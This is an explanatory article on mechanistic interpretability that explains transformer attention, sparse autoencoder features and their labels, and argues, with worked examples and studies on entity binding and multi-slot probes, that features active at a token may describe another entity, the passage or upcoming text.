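# When the sparse features active at a token do not describe that token's entity

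## Positions, attention and sparse features

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what those numbers represent and how a model uses them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the numbers at one position in a text as a short list of *features*. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code error". The method has spread quickly, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of it for language alone.

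The sparse features active at a person's name may describe that person, but they can also represent somebody else, the passage as a whole, or the words the model is about to produce. A feature's label seldom shows which, yet interpreters often read the list of active features as a description of the person named. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) give the example "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They suggest that Alice's tallness may be represented both where the text describes Alice and where it describes Bob. How it could get into Bob's sentence depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, moves information between positions.

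### Positions and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical tokenizer would cut the example into eight.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Alice | is | tall | . | Bob | is | cool | . |

Each token occupies one *position* in the sequence, but a name can be split into two tokens and so occupy two positions. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so the split can depend on whether a space comes before the name. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

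The model keeps a separate vector at every position. It starts as the token's embedding, an entry from a fixed table, so the two full stops in the example start out alike (apart from any marking of their place in the sequence). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. For the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, one layer does this:

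$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues developed this view on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still describes the stream as a communication channel that all components share. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. The vector at a full stop therefore holds content that later positions may draw on and also produces a prediction.

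The older name for these vectors was "embeddings", which suggests that each one represents its own token. Elhage and colleagues dropped the name in 2021, partly because they believed that the residual stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token". They mentioned this only in passing and gave no measurements.

### How attention moves content

Only the attention blocks move information between positions. Each block sums the outputs of several *heads* that run in parallel. A *causal mask* restricts every head so that position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without it, the model, which learns by predicting the next token, would have access to later tokens and the prediction would be trivial.

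In the example, the mask prevents information in Bob's sentence from reaching positions 1 to 4. If a feature for coolness is active at "Alice", it must come from what training associated with that name, or from a prediction about the coming text. The mask does not block information from Alice's sentence from reaching Bob's, so attention at position 8 can draw on every word of both sentences.

What a single head does falls into two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in matrix form. The *QK circuit* (query-key) scores each available position $j$ against the current position $i$, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

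$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128, against hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions in the residual stream. The *OV circuit* (output-value) then takes the vectors at those positions, transforms them, and adds them up in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

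The matrix $W_{OV}$ passes on only part of each vector because the head is narrow. It does not affect which positions the head reads from, so a researcher can study where content comes from while holding fixed what gets copied, or the reverse.

As an invented example, suppose vectors have two coordinates, " tall" at position 3 has the vector (2, 0), and the first coordinate is 0 at every other position. A head at position 8, the second full stop, gives position 3 a score of 2.15 and each of the other seven positions a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into a weight of 0.55 for position 3 and about 0.06 for each of the others. If the head's OV matrix keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, position 8 receives 0.55 × (2, 0) = (1.1, 0). If another head has also copied (0, 2.1) from " cool" to position 8, and the full stop's own embedding is (0, 0), the vector at position 8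 is (1.1, 2.1).

Neither trait describes the full stop itself. Attention carried both there from earlier positions, so the fact that a trait came from elsewhere does not distinguish Alice's from Bob's. The traits differ in their *source position*, the earlier position from which attention carried the content, which is " tall" in one case and " cool" in the other. The sum (1.1, 2.1) does not record source positions.

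Copying can also happen in stages. One head might copy " tall" to the first full stop, and a head in a later layer might copy it from there to " Bob". Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a *virtual attention head*. The last head in the chain copies from a position that only relayed the information.

MLP blocks move nothing between positions. They multiply the vector at one position by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of memory: each unit responds to a pattern in the vector and, in proportion to its response, adds a fixed vector of its own. The pattern can span material that attention has brought together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how an 18-layer model completes a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, and found a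 feature in one of the earliest layers that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan" at the position of "Jordan". Features for the man then contribute, by way of attention, to the answer "basketball" several positions later. MLP blocks can in this way supply facts that the text never stated. (The features in that study came from a transcoder, on which more below.)

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual coordinates of these vectors rarely mean anything a person could name. Even individual MLP units mostly respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*. Models seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving each property a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary directions.

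The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature $k$ is active. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are

$$f_k(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $w_k$, $b_k$ and $c$ are further learned quantities. Training minimises

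$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x)\, \|d_k\|\,\right]$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The loss is therefore low when the SAE reconstructs $x$ closely with few active features. Neither term depends on what the features mean, so it is an empirical finding that their directions often match recognisable concepts. Any claim about which person they concern is also empirical.

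This example uses the vector (1.1, 2.1) from the second full stop and a dictionary of three features: "tall" with direction (1, 0), "cool" with direction (0, 1), and "rain" with direction (0.6, −0.8). Each encoder vector equals its feature's direction, each $b_k$ is −0.1, and $c$ is zero.

- "tall": 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0
- "cool": 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0
- "rain": (0.6 × 1.1) − (0.8 × 2.1) − 0.1 = −1.12, which ReLU sets to 0

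The reconstruction is 1.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 1) = (1.0, 2.0). It is off by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the sparsity term adds 0.03, so the loss on this vector is 0.05. At position 8, the end of a sentence about Bob, an interpreter finds two active features, "cool" at 2.0 and "tall" at 1.0.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ strongest features. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE on the output of an attention or MLP block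 describes what that component contributed, whereas one on the residual stream describes everything that has accumulated there, including copied material.

Research on SAE features also often uses three related tools. A *transcoder* learns to produce the output of an MLP block from its input, so its features represent steps in a computation as well as the contents of a vector. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property that researchers chose in advance. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, not that the model uses it. An *averaged direction*, the simplest of the three, is the mean activation over one set of texts minus the mean over another. Researchers used this method to obtain a direction for refusal from harmful and harmless instructions.

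Probes have an advantage in the Alice and Bob case because the person who builds a probe can specify the entity in the label. Bogdan and Lindsey trained theirs to predict, at a given position, the trait of one particular character and, separately, the trait of each other character introduced so far. An SAE is trained without such labels, so its dictionary will distinguish "this person is tall" from "the previous person is tall" only if the distinction helps with reconstruction and sparsity.

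### How a feature gets its label

After training, a feature has an index number but no name. To name it, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages where the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages. For the feature they call "Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

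With millions of features, nobody can read all the passages, so a language model often reads the excerpts and writes a description of each feature. Researchers can score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on held-out text. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such automatic descriptions but generally found human-written labels more reliable.

A feature's effect on the output is another kind of evidence. Multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens it directly makes more or less likely. Ameisen and colleagues found that features tied to particular input tokens are common in early layers, and *output features*, which promote particular next tokens, are common in late ones. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model continued with "DAG", and they labelled one of the active features "say DAG". Features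 in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to name. For these, they also looked at which other features each one connects to.

A label may summarise either the text that activates a feature or the text that the feature helps to produce, and the two can differ. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis that further examples could refute. Templeton and colleagues tested whether, when a feature is active, "the relevant concept is reliably present in the context". A "tall" feature that was active at the end of Bob's sentence would pass this test, because somebody in the context is tall. Even if training and automatic description introduced no errors, the label would not identify that person.

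### One position at a time

A standard SAE computes its features from one vector, so $f_k(x)$ in the equations above depends only on $x$, not on the neighbouring tokens or the attention weights that brought the content in. Suppose the text had read "Bob is tall and cool." and attention had again delivered (1.1, 0) and (0, 2.1) to the final full stop. The SAE would return the same list, "cool" at 2.0 and "tall" at 1.0, even though both features are true of Bob in this text and only one is in the original.

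A real model might avoid the clash by writing Alice's trait along a different direction from Bob's, and a large enough dictionary might then contain a feature for each. The architecture allows this but does not require it.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how much standard SAEs leave implicit by encoding each vector separately. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature had been active, later vectors stayed more aligned than usual with its direction. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts spliced together from unrelated sentences, so it depended on the document's coherence and not just on sentence grammar. Adding feature activity from earlier tokens to the SAE's reconstruction of a later vector reduced the error, but only when the activity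 came from the true preceding text. Part of the vector at a position therefore continues earlier activity, and the standard feature list does not distinguish that part from what is new. The experiment does not show whether a persisting signal still concerns the person who first triggered it.

Several newer designs link positions to one another. Luo and colleagues give each feature a learned rate at which its past activity carries over. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that pushes some features to take similar values at adjacent tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average vector over a span of text, on the grounds that conceptual features in an ordinary SAE often activate at scattered positions. These changes make it easier to see what a stretch of text is about, but they do not attach a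 feature to a person. An average over both sentences of the example would mix Alice's trait with Bob's more thoroughly than the vector at any single full stop does.

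## From "active at this token" to "true of this entity"

An interpreter who finds "cool" and "tall" active at the end of Bob's sentence, and concludes that Bob is both, has made an inference that interpreters seldom write out. This is the *bound reading*, and it runs as follows:

1. Each position has its own vector.
2. The features active in one vector all describe one thing.
3. That thing is the entity that the token at this position names.

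Therefore the active features describe that entity.

The claim about separate vectors is true of any standard transformer, but it is less useful to an interpreter than it seems, because a person in a text usually occupies more than one position. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models keep track of who lives where. They found the information that pairs a person with a place both at the person's name and at the token right after it, and had to treat the two positions as a unit. The claims that a vector has one subject, and that the token names that subject, are much more doubtful.

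### Why the reading attracts

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up one vector for each feature in it. For a red square and a blue circle, the sum is

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

and for a blue square and a red circle it is exactly the same. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a red apple and a green pear, and trace a simple form of it back to 1961. Its usual name is the "superposition catastrophe". (Superposition here means adding several objects together, whereas in the previous section it meant having more features than dimensions.) Relations suffer in the same way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum cannot distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara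 perched on a duck.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, show how to measure what the sum leaves out. They describe a scene by a feature code $F$, which records the features present, and an object code $O$, which records the combinations of features present. The binding information in a representation $Z$, beyond what the features alone account for, is

$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z)$$

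where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. If the two scenes above are the only possible ones and equally likely, $F$ is the same in both, and knowing it leaves one bit of uncertainty about $O$. The plain sum supplies none of that bit, however accurately it records the colours and shapes.

An SAE's reconstruction is also a sum of directions, so a list of features for a vector that covers two objects can have this ambiguity. Separate token positions appear to remove it. If "red" is active at the token "square" and "blue" at the token "circle", the interpreter can match colours to shapes by position. Greff and colleagues survey networks built to work this way. Some tie each object's slot to a location in an image, which makes it easy to route information, but an object that moves may then change slots. Similarly, an entity in a text changes position whenever a later sentence mentions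 it again.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that separate positions matter. They trained probes on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and give each patch a position, plus one extra position that summarises the whole image. For a scene with several objects, the summary position contained less than half of the binding information, while a probe that could use all the patch positions recovered nearly all of it. This does not show that the bound reading is correct, because the successful probe combined many positions and could have succeeded even if individual patches also contained information about neighbouring objects.

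### One vector, several subjects

Attention writes content from other positions into the vector, which is how "tall" could reach the end of Bob's sentence in the earlier example. Models appear to use this routinely when they group things together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that language models gather information about all the members of a group at the last member's token. After "Pete loves jam", the position of "jam" also contains information about Pete, so a later question about jam can lead attention to that position and retrieve Pete. An interpreter who took everything there as a description of jam would attribute Pete's traits to the jam.

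The evidence for this comes mainly from patching rather than from SAE features. In patching, researchers replace activations and observe the model's answers. In a related result, Bogdan and Lindsey used linear probes to decode the previous character's trait at positions that describe the current character.

The premise that a vector has one subject holds before the first attention block, where the vector contains only the token's own embedding. But at that stage the vector represents a word, not a specific entity. "Jordan" could be a basketball player, a country or a river, and the model needs attention to bring in information from "Michael". Features could therefore describe a person only in layers where attention has already mixed information across positions.

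### Positions that name nobody

Training gives a model no direct reason to describe the current token. At each position $i$, the loss is

$$-\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

so the vector at that position lowers the loss if it helps to predict the next token, or if later positions can draw on it for their own predictions. A description of the entity is useful only as far as it serves one of these purposes. At a name it often does, since the following text is likely to concern that person. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the useful content was the rest of the abbreviation, and this is where the "say DAG" feature was active.

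Most tokens also name no entity. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." only two of the eight do. Bogdan and Lindsey read each character's trait at the full stops, because their preliminary analyses suggested that full stops encoded traits more robustly than randomly chosen tokens did. Each character's description began with a name, followed by four sentences that implied a trait, mostly with "they" as the subject. Probes at these full stops predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly, although on a literal version of the bound reading a full stop describes nobody.

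An interpreter could replace "the entity that the token names" with "the entity under discussion", so that the bound reading also covers full stops, pronouns and verbs. But the interpreter must then decide from the text who is under discussion, and a feature labelled "tall" doesn't confirm that choice. At the end of "Bob is cool", an interpreter using the revised premise would still assign Alice's height to Bob.

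### What a missing feature shows

The inference also has a negative form, that if "tall" is not active at "Alice", the model does not represent Alice as tall. Word order alone is often enough to make this inference fail. In "Alice is tall", the causal mask keeps "tall" out of the vector at "Alice", so that vector is the same as in "Alice is short". In "Tall Alice", attention can carry the trait to the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this point about "Tim loves tea". The model cannot copy "tea" back to "Tim", so it needs another way to answer "Who loves tea?"

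Bogdan and Lindsey tested how far word order affects what models can do. Their hardest prompts put two people and two verbs before one object:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

Neither person's relation to the food is complete until the word "food", which encourages the model to store both relations at that position. The researchers then asked who prepared or consumed what. Qwen3-32B, the smallest model they tested, scored barely above chance, and much larger open models regularly gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly most consistently. A model that stored one relation correctly and guessed the other would still score 75 per cent.

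Models did substantially better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Bogdan and Lindsey's explanation is that each person's name can then hold that person's relation to the food. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so where they stored the relations is inferred. Still, the results suggest that the position where a fact is stored can depend on the phrasing, and that an interpreter who always looks at the name will sometimes look in the wrong place.

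A trait that comes before the name can still be missing from the list of active features, because the SAE's dictionary may have no feature for it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's performance, so they captured information that its dictionary had missed. If an interpreter finds no "tall" feature at "Tall Alice", the reason may be a gap in the dictionary rather than anything about Alice.

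### Binding without a shared position

If the name cannot hold a trait that comes after it, the model needs some way to connect the two when a question arrives. Feng and Steinhardt studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and that end with a question about one of them. They proposed that the model tags "Alice" and "France" with matching *binding IDs*, and "Bob" and "Thailand" with a different pair, instead of storing the whole fact, Alice included, at the position of "France". Under this proposal, the model answers a question about Alice by finding the country whose tag matches hers.

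The researchers tested this by patching activations in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Suppose a second text places Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan, and the researchers copy the activations at "Italy" over those at "France". If the position of "Italy" stored a fact about Carol, the model would then have no country for Alice. In tests of this kind, the model instead assigned the new country to the original person. When the researchers also replaced the name, the model answered correctly for the new person and had no clear answer for the old one.

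They also changed the activations' apparent positions. They could do this without changing the activations' content because attention in these models supplies position information at every layer. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of whose it was.

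Feng and Steinhardt then asked whether a tag is simply a vector that the model adds to the content. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, this would mean

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ is the content and $b$ the tag. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, then added it at one position and subtracted it at the other to exchange the tags. The table gives the accuracy of the answers when judged against the original text, with a correction for the model's overall preference for some answers.

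| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging the tags on one side reversed the answers, and exchanging them on both sides restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags are averaged directions, not features from a sparse dictionary, but they are a problem for anyone interpreting such features. If the additive account is right, the content at each position is the same before and after the exchange. An interpreter could find features for "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand" active at the same positions both times, while the model gives opposite answers about who lives where.

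The tags also worked across different kinds of text. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added tags estimated from another task. Tags from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" restored accuracy to 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags. These sentences list all the names before any country, so a shared clause cannot explain the pairing. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31.

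Feng and Steinhardt found one exception, in a multiple-choice task where the prompt assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative". An instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters stored each letter together with its option. Replacing the activations at the end of an option and at the space after it almost completely changed which letter the model chose. This replacement would have made no difference if the model had used tags. Models can therefore bind by shared location in some tasks, and an interpreter has to find out which mechanism the model uses for a given text.

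Later work examined what the tags consist of. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order in which a text introduces its entities and attributes. Moving activations along this subspace made the model give an entity a different attribute. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result on apparent locations if the order number stays in the vector after the model writes it there. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examines the query and key vectors that attention heads compare. It separates a subspace for order, usually of two or three dimensions, from a nine- or ten-dimensional one for the item's identity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes unreliable as a tag in the middle of long lists, where models rely more on other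 mechanisms.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity–attribute pairs and a question to test when tags appear. They swapped averaged tag directions and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other attribute. The answer always switched when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute. The rate dropped to 44 per cent when training had restricted every token to one of these roles, and to 23 per cent when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100 per cent. It received the whole sequence as one vector and kept no separate vector for each position, so this sign of tagging can appear even where the bound reading's starting premise is false. Li and Webb leave open how such a network implements the mechanism.

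Tags may be hard to find in a list of SAE features. Wattenberg and Viégas note that a tag only has to differ from the other tags in the same text. Across many texts, tags could be close to random, and dictionary learning might find no pattern in them. If tags follow order of mention, an SAE might learn a feature such as "second item in the list". Even so, the link between Alice and France is a match between the tags at two positions, and an interpreter who reads one position at a time will not see it.

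### If only the labels are wrong

The strongest way to defend the bound reading is to give up its simplest form but keep the features. If a model represents tallness along one direction for Alice and another for Bob, the only mistake is labelling both features "tall".

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple way for a network to do this. It leaves the current content $x$ as it is and passes the other content $y$ through a matrix $A$ before adding it:

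$$r = x + A y$$

Take the earlier example, in which Bob's sentence contributes 2.1 of "cool" and Alice's contributes 1.1 of "tall", and let the vectors have four coordinates. Two of them record tallness and coolness for the entity being described, and the other two record the same traits for the entity before it. The matrix $A$ moves the first pair of coordinates into the second pair. The final full stops of the two texts now have different vectors:

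- "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." gives (0, 2.1, 1.1, 0).
- "Bob is tall and cool." gives (1.1, 2.1, 0, 0).

With two coordinates, both texts gave (1.1, 2.1). A dictionary with a feature for each of the four directions would produce different lists for the two texts, but it would use two features for one concept.

Some evidence supports this defence. Bogdan and Lindsey's probes found largely separate directions for the current and the previous entity, which they call slots. They also warn that standard automatic labelling may mislabel features for the previous entity, because it relies on the text immediately around the strongest activations. A feature for "the previous entity is tall" would be most active in passages about all sorts of people, each mentioned just after somebody tall. A labeller might find no trait common to the people being described, or might notice the earlier sentences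 and label the feature simply "tall".

The defence still depends on the matrix $A$ keeping the directions apart. Wattenberg and Viégas present their account as conjecture, and point out that nothing guarantees that the matrices in real attention heads do this. If $A$ barely changed the vectors it multiplies, Alice's height and Bob's would have almost the same direction, and no label could distinguish them. Bogdan and Lindsey's result makes this less likely for the traits and models they tested, but it comes from probes, and an SAE may not divide the same vectors in the same way.

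Better labels would also change what the interpreter concludes. But the label "the previous entity is tall" does not identify Alice, so the interpreter must still check the text to see who came before Bob. The list at the end of Bob's sentence would also still contain a feature that is not about Bob, which contradicts the bound reading's conclusion even if every feature is sound. An interpreter who sees an active feature should consider at least the following referents.

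| What the feature is about | Where it is active | Feature | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | " Bob", in an early layer | The token " Bob" | Invented example; Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features for particular tokens are common in early layers |
| The entity named there | "Jordan", in a prompt about Michael Jordan | Michael Jordan | Transcoder feature |
| The entity under discussion, where the token does not name it | The last full stop in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." | "cool", of Bob | Invented example; Bogdan and Lindsey read such traits with probes |
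| The previous entity | The same full stop | "tall", of Alice | Invented example; Bogdan and Lindsey read such traits with probes |
| The passage | A preposition in a scientific text | Prepositions in scientific or statistical writing | Sparse dictionary feature, cited by Wattenberg and Viégas |
| The coming text | "N", after "The National Digital Analytics Group (" | "say DAG" | Transcoder feature |
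| A link to another position | "Alice", in "Alice lives in the capital city of France" | The tag that matches the one on "France" | Averaged direction, from Feng and Steinhardt |

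## Features that describe another entity

The best evidence that a position can hold another entity's traits comes from probes, patching and steering. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes to read the traits of several characters at one position, then changed activations to find out which questions the model uses those traits to answer. They did not examine SAE features, so applying their results to a feature list requires a further inference.

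### A probe with several slots

An ordinary trait probe learns one direction for "tall" and uses it at every position. If a model stores Alice's height along one direction in the sentence about her and along another in the sentence about Bob, such a probe will miss one of them. A researcher could instead train a separate probe for each combination of position and character, but each probe would learn from a small share of the data, and it would be hard to tell which probes rely on the same directions.

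Bogdan and Lindsey's *multi-slot probe* is a compromise. It has $K$ linear classifiers, which they call slots, and all characters share them. Each character also has a *router*, which sets how much each slot counts towards predicting that character's trait. For the residual stream vector $h_t$ at position $t$, the router $R_e$ of character $e$ produces $K$ weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t)$$

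Each slot $k$ has its own matrix $W_k$, which gives every possible trait a score. The probe adds up the slots' scores in proportion to the router's weights and turns the total into probabilities:

$$z_{k,t} = W_k^{\top} h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\right)$$

Training adjusts the slots and routers together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{e} \sum_{t \ge t_e} \text{CrossEntropy}(p_{e,t},\, y_e)$$

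where $y_e$ is the character's true trait and $t_e$ is the first position at which the probe reads that character's description. The labels specify whose trait to predict, but nothing in the loss assigns a slot to the current character or the previous one. If slots specialise in that way, it is because doing so improves the predictions.

The invented vector from earlier, (0, 2.1, 1.1, 0) at the end of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", illustrates this. Suppose slot 1 reads "tall" and "cool" from the first two coordinates, and slot 2 reads them from the last two. Bob's router weights slots 1 and 2 by 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice's router weights them by 0.1 and 0.9.

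- For Bob, "tall" scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 and "cool" scores 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.89, so the probe predicts "cool" with probability 0.86.
- For Alice, "tall" scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and "cool" scores 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.21, so it predicts "tall" with probability 0.69.

With only one slot, every router would have to give it a weight of 1, and the probe would make the same prediction for Alice and Bob.

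### What the probe found

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 45 of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story, each with one of 15 traits, such as athletic, honest or calm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions, which implied the trait through behaviour. For example, one character watches raindrops run down windowpanes and collects smooth stones from riverbeds. A probe that succeeds on such text detects a trait the model has inferred, not just an adjective copied from the prompt.

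The probe read the full stop of each of the four sentences about each of the eight characters, so each prompt supplied 32 vectors. Each vector had a label for every character introduced so far, giving 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 labelled examples per prompt. The researchers kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. They assigned each prompt entirely to training or testing, because the narrative context shared by its characters could otherwise have inflated the accuracy.

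With four slots, the probe predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained decodable deep into the passage. One slot, the *current-entity slot*, specialised in the character the text was describing, and another, the *prior-entity slot*, specialised in the character before that one.

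The overall accuracy, averaged over all 144 examples, depends on how many slots the probe has:

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

Most of the examples concern characters from much earlier in the list, which helps explain why these figures look low next to "almost perfect". Only 32 of the 144 concern the current character, so a probe that got only those right would score 22 per cent. Another 28 concern the character just before, and getting those right as well would raise the score by 19 points, to 42 per cent. In Qwen3-32B the second slot added 17 points, about what one would expect if it mainly served to read the previous character.

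The slots could in principle be a by-product of the probe's design. To check, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for each combination of position and character. The pattern was much the same. Accuracy was high for the current character and raised for the previous one, and a trace of the first character persisted, but overall accuracy was only 50.3 per cent.

The researchers then compared the directions that the two slots read. The correlation between their weights was .11, so the direction for "the current character is calm" is a poor guide to the direction for "the previous character is calm". They also tested whether the slots arrange the traits in the same way. Within each slot, they measured how similar every trait's weights were to every other trait's, and then correlated the two sets of similarities. The result was .34. If the model copied traits into the prior-entity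 slot by a pure rotation, the similarities would be preserved and this correlation would be close to 1, so copying a trait also seems to change its relations to other traits. But the weights show which directions help a classifier, and these may not be exactly the directions along which the model writes. Noisier estimates for the previous character would also lower the correlation.

The probe's main weakness here is that it was applied only to full stops. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) applied ordinary linear probes to the object's name in smaller models. In their texts, a cup and a bowl each had one colour in reality and another in a painting, and the text ended with a phrase like "Consider the cup". At the target object's name, the best probes for its own colours were only 7 percentage points more accurate than probes for the other object's colours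 in Qwen2.5-3B, and 9 points more accurate in Pythia-2.8b. Adding about 16 sentences of filler removed this advantage. So another entity's traits can be decoded at a noun as well as at punctuation, though Steele et al. did not look for separate current and prior slots.

### When a user and an assistant take turns

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probing with conversations in which the user and the assistant alternated, each describing one character per turn. They gave the probe five slots this time, and the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. During either speaker's turn, the prior-entity slot held the trait of the character the other speaker had just described.

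The probe did not find separate, fixed sets of directions for the user's characters and the assistant's. A further slot represented earlier characters from the same speaker, which were the assistant's in an assistant turn and the user's in a user turn. What the directions represent therefore depends on who is speaking now. Some emotion directions similarly distinguish the present speaker from the other speaker without belonging permanently to either. If an interpreter studied only assistant turns and labelled the prior-entity directions "the user's character", the label would be wrong in every user turn, where those directions represent the assistant's character.

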